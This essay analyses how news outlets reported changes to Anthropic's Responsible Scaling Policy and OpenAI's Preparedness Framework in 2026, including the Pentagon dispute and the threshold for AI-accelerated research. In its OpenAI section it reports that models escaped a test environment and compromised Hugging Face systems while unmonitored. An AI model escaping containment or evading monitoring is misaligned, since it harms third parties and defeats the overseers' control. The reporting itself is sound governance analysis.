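Others objected to the withdrawal of the promise, whatever its merits. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in a widely read AI newsletter, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The 2023 policy supports this complaint more than the news reports did. In it, Anthropic told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, and foresaw a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency and only after consulting governments. In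 February 2026 it loosened the policy substantially without claiming an emergency. Karnofsky wrote that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high.

Anthropic changed the policy through its own procedure, so it did not break the rules in force. But people who had relied on the 2023 wording, including anyone who took a job at the company because of it, could reasonably feel misled.

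### GovAI's second thoughts

Williams and Freund of GovAI at first disliked the end of the pause commitment because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. When a company stops work even though stopping hurts it badly, people believe the danger is real. Williams and Freund doubted that people would react similarly if Anthropic admitted the same danger in a Risk Report but kept selling the model.

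Their view improved when they considered Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor footnote to avoid pausing, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the last option, and had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

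They also explained the change more clearly than any of the news reports. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could in theory produce the same safeguards, but the starting point matters a great deal because a company that is unsure about its rivals will probably stay where it started.

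Williams and Freund found further changes that the three outlets did not report. Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and dropped its plan to keep assessing cyberattacks, and the policy did not explain either change. Anthropic had also stopped promising a written case that it had controlled the risks of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work. A reporter would have had to compare the tables in the two versions to notice that radiological and nuclear weapons had been removed.

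They approved with reservations. Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They thought it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability level. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

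### Amodei's defence in October

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record eight months later. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, he said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons and had turned away companies controlled by China. He presented such decisions as part of a "race to the top", Anthropic's term for competition that pushes AI companies to become safer.

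The Mythos delay is relevant to the old promise, which covered delaying releases as well as pausing training. Anthropic kept a leading model from most customers for four months, which is a long time, under a policy that critics had described as giving up on restraint. The delay fits Karnofsky's hope that companies would compete through what they visibly do and worry less about how their policies are worded.

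But Anthropic had already trained Mythos, so the delay is weak evidence of whether it would stop training a more dangerous successor. The delay was also voluntary. A written rule lets outsiders ask whether a delay was due and whether it happened. Without one, the public hears about the delays the company chooses to mention, but has no list of the times it considered waiting and went ahead.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a reply by Amodei to one of the company's critics the following week. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with bold stands, some requiring substantial sacrifices, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considered inadequate. In his view, the company could be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation required. Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety.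 They don't show whether it would give up its place among the leading companies, which was the sacrifice the 2023 promise had been about.

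## The Pentagon dispute as an explanation of Anthropic's change

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company until Friday to let the military use Claude more freely. The dispute probably does not explain the revision, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up limits in its usage policy, a different document, and Anthropic refused. But CNN, Engadget and Gizmodo reported the two events together, and their readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy to satisfy the Pentagon.

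### From the contract to the blacklist

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in summer 2025. The text is not public, but Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* reconstructs events from both sides' descriptions of the negotiations. According to the post, the Pentagon first agreed to follow Anthropic's usage policy like any other customer, but in January 2026 asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" instead. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. The dispute was public by 15 February, when Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials might end the partnership.

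Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two penalties at the meeting on 24 February, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). He could declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would require other companies that work with the Pentagon to certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows. Or the government could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Michigan Public (2026), citing a source familiar with the meeting, reported that Amodei repeated both of his limits there.

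Two days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. The talks failed, and by 28 February President Trump had ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). On 5 March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the Pentagon planned to remove Claude from its classified networks within six months.

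### Two policies with similar vocabulary

| | Usage policy | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What customers may do with Claude | Catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models |
| At issue that week | Surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons | The commitment to pause |
| Who wanted a change | The Pentagon | Anthropic |
| Result | Anthropic kept both limits | Anthropic dropped the commitment |

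As an example of surveillance, Amodei said that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that a powerful AI system could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Fortune (2026) located the two limits in Anthropic's contract terms and the safeguards built into Claude. Anthropic would have had to change those to allow this use, but not the RSP, because surveillance is not one of the policy's capability thresholds.

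Hegseth could have made the same demand even if Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause, because he wanted freer use of a model the military already had. The commitment applied to future models, and dropping it did not give the Pentagon anything it is known to have asked for.

The two policies overlap in places. Under version 3.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the RSP, and Anthropic expects its threshold for sabotage by AI systems may one day apply to systems used inside government. A senior defence official also told Axios that the government could use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt its model without any safeguards. Taken literally, that would mean removing the ASL-3 filters against biological weapons, but Anthropic kept those in version 3.0, so it made no concession there either.

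The stories were easy to confuse because both involved "safeguards". In the RSP, the word mostly refers to protections against catastrophic misuse and theft, but in the Pentagon dispute it meant the two limits on military use. Both Axios headlines and Gizmodo's *Pete Hegseth Gives Anthropic Choice to Abandon AI Safeguards* used it in the second sense, as did Amodei when he offered to keep serving the military "with our two requested safeguards in place". A reader who learned on Tuesday that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its safeguards, and then that Anthropic had loosened its safety policy, had good reason to think the Pentagon had won.

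### CNN's two versions

CNN revised its account of whether Anthropic's policy change was linked to the Pentagon dispute after publication. The website of CP24, a Canadian news channel, preserves what appears to be the earlier version, in which CNN wrote that it was "not clear" that the change was related to the meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic had not yet replied to CNN's request for comment.

In the updated version of *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco replaced that sentence with one calling the change "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks, which they attributed to one unnamed source familiar with the matter. They also added a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, who praised the new policy's transparency but, in the part CNN printed, did not mention the Pentagon. CNN noted at the end that it had updated the story "with additional information", but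 did not identify the changed sentence. The CP24 copy still has the older account.

The headline on the updated version still placed the change "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon". The timing is accurate, but the wording could lead readers to conclude that the dispute caused the change, which the article now denies.

In both versions, CNN also mistakenly wrote that the policy change came "a day after" Hegseth set his deadline, although elsewhere in the article it put both events on Tuesday. This small error matters because it implies that Anthropic had a night to react to the ultimatum.

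CNN may have misled readers more when it wrote that Anthropic had noted its policy was "out of step with Washington's current anti-regulatory political climate", which sounds as if the company was trying to fit in with the government. In its announcement, Anthropic had actually complained about that climate, because it had hoped for government action on AI safety.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told a CNN presenter that the shift was about Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than military pressure, according to the summary in SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Anthropic did not give this explanation itself, and the summary does not include Horowitz's reasons.

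### Engadget and Gizmodo

The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* places the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". That order of events is probably right. A copy of Reuters' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), which relayed the Axios story, is marked 12:37 pm with no time zone. TIME posted its exclusive on the new policy at 3 pm Eastern, according to Issuepedia's web index entry *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), so Reuters was first unless its timestamp is in Pacific time. But "in the wake of" also suggests a cause, and the article's only evidence for one is the date.

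Engadget called the Pentagon's pressure "the elephant in the room" because neither Anthropic's announcement nor TIME had mentioned it. The omission could mean that Anthropic was hiding the real reason, but one would also expect it if the Pentagon had nothing to do with the change. Engadget reported no denial from Anthropic, so its readers saw only the suspicious interpretation.

The article also misreported the part of the Axios story that could have helped readers distinguish the two policies. Axios had reported that Anthropic was willing to "adapt", or loosen somewhat, its usage policies for the Pentagon. Engadget wrote "adopt", which makes the offer unintelligible. It also wrote that Amodei was said to have approached Palantir, Anthropic's partner, about the use of Claude in the Venezuela raid. Axios had reported that the Pentagon claimed Anthropic raised concerns and that Amodei denied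 it.

To its credit, Engadget quoted Painter's "frog-boiling" warning, which had appeared in TIME. But it also repeated the metaphor in the line under its headline, directly below the reference to Pentagon pressure, although Painter had been talking about the loss of fixed thresholds.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* went further and presented the new RSP and the military negotiations as parts of one retreat, but it was also more open about the evidence against this reading. It reported that Anthropic had told the Wall Street Journal the two were unrelated, then added that "it's hard not to read the change in that light". Near the end, it conceded that Anthropic was possibly, "maybe even likely", going to loosen the policy anyway. People who read only the headline would miss how little anyone knew, which the full article makes fairly clear.

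Gizmodo's second example of a retreat was missile defence. Citing Semafor, it reported that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic in December whether Claude could launch missiles autonomously to shoot down other missiles, and that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for this. This is evidence that Anthropic bargained with the military over limits on military use, but it does not help explain the change to the RSP.

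Neither Engadget's article nor Gizmodo's carries a correction or clarification. On 25 February, Tech Brew's *A red line deadline for Anthropic* (2026) avoided the problem by describing Anthropic as resisting the Pentagon despite "separately" rolling back some of its protections. The non-profit Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered both events but introduced them as two topics.

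### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

The meeting itself can't have caused the change. Anthropic released a new policy, a roadmap and a first Risk Report that day, too much to have written in an afternoon, and Painter had already read a draft of the policy. Kaplan described nearly a year of discussion inside the company, and Karnofsky said his own push began in February 2025, before Anthropic signed the Pentagon contract. Painter doesn't work for Anthropic, but Kaplan and Karnofsky do and might want to play down outside pressure.

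A more plausible theory is that months of pressure from the Pentagon helped an existing proposal win approval. Anthropic could have withstood losing the $200 million contract, which was worth less than 1% of the $30 billion it had raised that month, but a blacklist that drove away other customers would have been far more serious. A company facing that threat might want to look less strict about safety in general, even if this particular change didn't help the military.

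The main problem with this theory is that Anthropic could have pleased the Pentagon more directly by loosening its limits on military use. The missile defence exception shows that it was willing to loosen them somewhat. It is hard to see why it would also give up its best-known safety promise, which Hegseth had not complained about, and then accept the blacklist rather than drop the two limits he had complained about.

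Amodei's refusal two days later and the March designation support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a failed attempt to appease the Pentagon could have ended the same way. His reported stand at the meeting is stronger evidence, because he was defending both limits on the day Anthropic published the new policy.

Anthropic's denials are weak evidence, since it would have denied a link whether or not there was one. Mowshowitz's essay is more informative. He accused Anthropic of breaking promises when it changed the RSP, but also gave it credit for standing up to the Pentagon. If he thought Anthropic had given in, he had every reason to say so.

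The release and the meeting also fell on the same day. The dispute was in the news from mid-February until well into March, so a release on almost any day in those weeks would have coincided with some development in it. Anthropic gave TIME an exclusive on the story, which makes it less likely that the company chose the day in the hope that bigger news would draw attention away from it. It is not known why Anthropic did not postpone the release once the meeting was arranged.

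### What the documents could settle that day

The most important fact is that Anthropic's usage policy is separate from the RSP, and a reporter could have established this on Tuesday afternoon by searching version 3.0 for "Usage Policy". The introduction says that the RSP focuses on catastrophic risks and that the usage policy and Anthropic's research on social effects "address other concerns". In the Axios story on the meeting, an Anthropic spokesperson describes the talks as "about our usage policy". Comparing the two passages takes a few minutes and no knowledge of AI safety, and Engadget had drawn on both the RSP and the Axios story.

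The documents did not show why Anthropic approved the change when it did. Any change to the RSP needs the board's approval, and Anthropic did not publish the date of the vote. A vote before January would have all but ruled out the Pentagon's new demand as a cause, while a vote in mid-February would have left it possible. CNN, Engadget and Gizmodo did not report the date or mention that the board had to approve the change.

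## Anthropic in 2026: the threshold for AI-accelerated research

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 and again in July, and searches found no news reports from the time on either edit. The threshold became financial news in November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The company told investors first that it might soon meet the threshold and then that it had. Much of the coverage treated this as a warning that AI would soon build itself, though the threshold can also be met by a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which could happen with people still running the research.

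### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

In version 3.0, Anthropic described the dangerous ability as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI systems improve or the productivity of researchers. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April, it explained that it meant the rate of improvement.

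In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power behind a model triples and methods become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of nine times the computing power. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that gain in one year.

If every researcher became twice as productive, computing power would still triple, because they would get no extra chips. At best, they would fit two years of work on efficiency into one and make their methods nine times as efficient, for a total gain of 27-fold. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and would spend more time waiting for them. The third row of the table shows the result if efficiency improves only 1.4 times as fast as before.

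| Year | Computing power | Efficiency | Total gain | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, best case | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Productivity doubles, chips are short | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Rate of progress doubles | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

If computing power kept growing at its normal rate, researchers would have to be at least three times as productive to meet the threshold. Under the other reading, Anthropic could arguably have declared the threshold met based on its own staff's reports. A LessWrong discussion posted by wunan cites a survey in which heavy AI users reported a median twofold speed-up, but it also includes doubts about that figure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

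Other figures can cause the same confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. This measures output, and much of the extra code may do little to improve the next model.

### What the four revisions changed

Version 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018–2024, which outsiders can study. Version 3.1 instead uses the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which nobody can observe. Anthropic wrote on its web page that neither of its two updates significantly changed the substance of the policy, but in the change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in how it applies the threshold.

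Version 3.2, issued at the end of April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time.

In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers a model that can replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could carry out every step from designing the agent to spreading it.

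That made the threshold easier to reach in one way, because the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but harder in another. A model that speeds up one difficult step for an expert team could have counted as significant help under the old wording, but it probably doesn't count as a substitute for the specialist under the new one. Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern". Judging that claim takes a biologist, though anyone could have seen in the redline that the comparison with COVID-19 had changed.

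Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and changed the research threshold again. The threshold now requires progress to be double the rate expected without AI and double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Previously, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but now this must seem likely.

Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut yearly progress from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI does so much of the research that progress stays at 9-fold. At the slower rate, a 9-fold gain would take two years instead of one, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, and the threshold could have counted as met under version 3.1. It is not met under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend may simply continue. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect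 runaway acceleration. The weakness is that progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended, and Anthropic would already depend on AI for much of its research.

Anthropic was more candid about this edit than about the April one, writing that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to give the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It lets outside reviewers each take a different section, so possibly no outsider will read the whole report.

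### What the press covered instead

Anthropic published a redline with each of these four versions, so a reporter could have found the changes in minutes. Searches found no article about any of the versions from the weeks they appeared. The lack of coverage is understandable for version 3.2, but the new weapons threshold would have made a story for a science reporter.

Some outlets were wrong about which version was in force. In October 2026, a Spanish-language report announced version 2.2 as new, 17 months after it took effect and three months after version 3.4 did. Checking the list of versions on Anthropic's policy page would have prevented the mistake.

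The research threshold also received little attention in August, when Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* observed that Axios and most other outlets led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) opened with a powerful unreleased model. The Next Web itself led with arguably the most urgent of these stories, an 11-month gap in the filters against biological weapons.

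The report also covered the threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", because its models were reaching the top scores on its best tests. An item on the investor site Webull reported that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe "the work" was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A reader would take that to be about productivity, a reading of the threshold that Anthropic had ruled out in April.

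### Three filings in 15 days

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article for the newsletter Future Shock that also credits a bot as an author.

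| Filing | Could Anthropic miss a big acceleration? | Has it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice only afterwards | Not addressed |
| 2 November | It had already happened | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model exceeds it |
| 10 November | It had already happened | Yes, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Anthropic wrote in the 9 November system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold.

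Both statements can be true because the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. The second depends on how fast AI is improving, and Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. The filing was about the direction of the company's research rather than the single model covered in the system card.

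Counting expectations makes sense because tests can detect faster progress only after the faster research has produced a model, and by then the next model may be well under way. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner pointed out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

### What METR could and could not confirm

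In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample, questions and framing.

On 5 November METR published a review of the same part of the August report, which Zinner describes. Anthropic had told the public that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the nine-fold example, that factor gives a yearly gain of about 76-fold, against the 81-fold needed to reach the threshold. Anthropic's public statement was accurate but did not show how close the figure was to 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last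 day the report covered, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR also published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some of the material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

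Those forecasts matter because Anthropic based its announcement five days later partly on what it expected from future models. METR's figure of 1.97 suggests that Anthropic was already close to the threshold in July, but it doesn't show whether the forecast was sound.

The threshold also depends on the choice of baseline. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that a speed-up in 2025 had come mostly from causes other than AI. If so, and if the speed-up lasted long enough, version 3.4 requires progress at double that faster rate. For example, if the yearly gain had risen from 9-fold to 15-fold for such reasons, the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 225-fold (15 × 15). If AI had caused the speed-up, the 81-fold threshold could still apply. A reporter would need Anthropic's internal data to know which was right, and even METR's researchers, who had read the unredacted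 report, were not certain.

### What Anthropic had to do next

Anthropic no longer has to stop anything when this threshold is met, because version 3.0 turned the old security requirement into an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, regular studies of Claude's behavior, and the Roadmap's goals for keeping records and testing safeguards.

Anthropic had already started or finished some of that work. It had begun the security projects by April. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had also built an automated system to attack its filters against biological weapons. It tested the system on three generations of filters, using the same eight questions it had given people in its bug bounties. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases and took a day or two, compared with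 weeks or months for the bounties.

It is less clear whether the announcement triggers the rule requiring outside review of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, those that cross the research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no current model is highly capable and that the rule does not yet apply. However, the plan listed beside the threshold commits the company to Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

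The promise to delay a model is easier to interpret. It covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it can apply to models that Anthropic expects to develop soon. But it also depends on clear or strong evidence about competitors, and the announcement provided no such evidence.

### TechCrunch and its copies

The first filing produced alarming headlines that did not mention the threshold, such as the Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026) on 27 October. But a day later, after a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

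TechCrunch, a technology news site, noticed the new wording on 2 November, the day Anthropic filed it. Its reporter found the change by reading a long financial document, without a critic pointing it out. Other sites soon copied the story, and the fullest copy is probably a Ukrainian translation by Сизов (2026). *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* quotes the new paragraph in full, with the important words in bold, and reports that no current model had crossed the threshold. It adds that sceptics see such filings partly as marketing.

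The article's interpretation is less reliable. It treats the threshold as Anthropic's definition of "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses that term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. The shorthand has some basis, because the research threshold is meant to detect the start of such a process, but readers could easily have thought that such a system was imminent. The article does not mention a doubling of progress, though one sentence would have been enough to explain it, and it quotes no outside expert.

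It also reports that Anthropic had built models without noticing how far their abilities had jumped. Anthropic had actually admitted to missing an acceleration in the pace of its development, which is also worrying but doesn't mean it had failed to notice what a particular model could do.

The copies added errors. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, wrote that Anthropic "told TechCrunch" about the new risk factors, although they were in a public filing. The original reported that Anthropic did not expect to be able to let Claude build new generations of models safely without meaningful human supervision. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), says that the company does not intend to do so, which changes a doubt about safety into a promise that would have been bigger news. Anthropic had told investors only that it was considering a change to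 the RSP to keep people in control of the work.

Samaniego (2026), in *Anthropic advierte que podría estar cerca de que la IA se mejore*, presented the story to Argentine readers as a change between two filings a week apart. This was sensible because the change was the news. Zinner took the same approach to the third filing and also checked the definition in the policy. He found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reporter who followed only those would have missed it.

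### The eve of the share sale

The Financial Times headlined its story "Anthropic's AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of IPO". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, drew on the headline and opening lines. According to Techkoll, the newspaper reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP, and that the news came the day before the shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic had disclosed it nine days before trading began. "Activated" also suggests that Anthropic had switched on new protections, when much of the plan was already in progress.

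On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, whose president Max Tegmark had criticised OpenAI's competitor clause in Fortune, published a statement condemning Anthropic for a "reckless race" to recursive self-improvement. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates. They also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. Famous names and a conflict, on the day before a record share sale, were much easier for reporters to write about than a definition.

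The statement, as Techkoll summarises it, is about whether Anthropic should be trying to automate AI research. That question matters more than whether the company has met its own threshold, but signatures can't settle either. Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while privately telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement was their competitive advantage. A reporter could have checked part of this in the S-1. Mowshowitz had already concluded from it that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. The S-1 was public, so "privately" was at least partly wrong, but Tegmark had good grounds for the rest.

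## OpenAI in August 2026: a rewrite announced after a security breach

The press ignored the four small revisions that Anthropic made between April and July 2026, but it reported on OpenAI's next revision before anyone outside the company could read it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework, which it had not revised for 16 months. In July, some of its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

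Searches found no new version of the framework by early December. OpenAI has since released Astra, still under the April 2025 version, which requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Reporters could not assess the new rules in August, but they could have compared OpenAI's conduct with the April 2025 version.

### Rewriting or tightening

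OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August 2026, mostly describes steps the company had already taken. It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also isolated more of its experiments from the internet and extended its automated monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it now needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it "will evolve" the document to bring these safeguards together. It gave no date or draft and did not identify any rule it meant to change.

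The stronger word "rewrite" probably came from a briefing that OpenAI held for reporters the same day. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, from the briefing and reported that the company was "in the process of rewriting" the framework. Constantin used the same verb in The Next Web and linked to Axios. Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026), in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine, relied on the post. It led with the safeguards and reported further down that OpenAI was "looking to evolve" the framework.

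Both approaches are defensible. "Evolve" was a routine word for OpenAI. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance, had included a promise to "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The August post alone gave journalists little reason to put the Preparedness Framework in a headline, but those who had heard that OpenAI was rewriting it had good reason to.

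Each article also contained details the others lacked, as well as its own mistakes. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI admitted in its post only that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Constantin's detail explains OpenAI's hurry better than anything in the post.

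She was less careful about how much computing power the new monitoring would use, calling it "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI estimated that it would use roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors. If that work takes 100 units, monitoring adds 20, which is a sixth of the total of 120. The share would be smaller still if the total included work that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

Maundrill described the new controls accurately but wrote that Astra workloads "remain paused" until they met the new security standard. OpenAI had written that some Astra training and testing already met the standard and that "a significant number" of workloads were still on hold. The difference between a partial and a full pause matters a great deal for the halt rule.

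eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* went further than any of them, reporting that OpenAI considered its original framework "obsolete" for systems that can hack autonomously. The word is not in OpenAI's post, or in the Axios article that eWeek credits for its quotation from Pachocki. Someone may have said it at the briefing, but it is hard to reconcile with a post in which OpenAI talked about building on the current framework.

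### The missing 2025 version

Axios, Constantin and eWeek all exaggerated when they wrote that most of the framework dated from 2023. Some older ideas survived, including the Critical level, but OpenAI had replaced the 2023 beta in April 2025 with a version that had new categories, a new scale and a new rule for releases. Axios had covered that revision with an interview on the day it came out.

OpenAI may have encouraged the mistake. It first disclosed the concern about Astra in its 7 August post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The post recalled that OpenAI had published the framework in December 2023, "well before" models had such abilities, but did not mention the 2025 version there.

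The framework's date affects how the announcement looks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published a day after the outlet's first story, said that many of the framework's concerns had been theoretical when OpenAI wrote it. That fairly describes 2023, but by April 2025 OpenAI was writing that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm", and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Readers who knew this could have seen the August announcement as late, while those who thought the document was nearly three years old would more likely have seen it as an overdue routine update.

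### Judging a promise

Without a text, nobody could tell whether the rewrite would make the rules stricter. OpenAI might turn its August controls into a written standard for Critical models, filling a gap. It might also replace the instruction to halt with something milder, as Anthropic had done in February with its own commitment to pause. The post suggests the rules would become stricter, since OpenAI said it wanted to bring the new safeguards into the framework, but the same revision could also drop the instruction to halt.

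In Axios' second story, outside commentators responded to the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more researchers without a pause. He also warned that market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment inside the company would affect how long such efforts lasted.

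Axios contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement the previous Friday that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and called the difference "a bit of a script flip". This was a good observation about the companies' public positions, but it also made the story about which company was more cautious. Readers could follow that story without knowing what either framework required.

The same article listed several people who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the group that reviews changes to the framework and had explained the April 2025 revision to Axios. Their departures made it reasonable to ask who was writing the major revision OpenAI was promising.

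### Had OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team?

A dispute about staffing had started the day before. On 17 August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Constantin added that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

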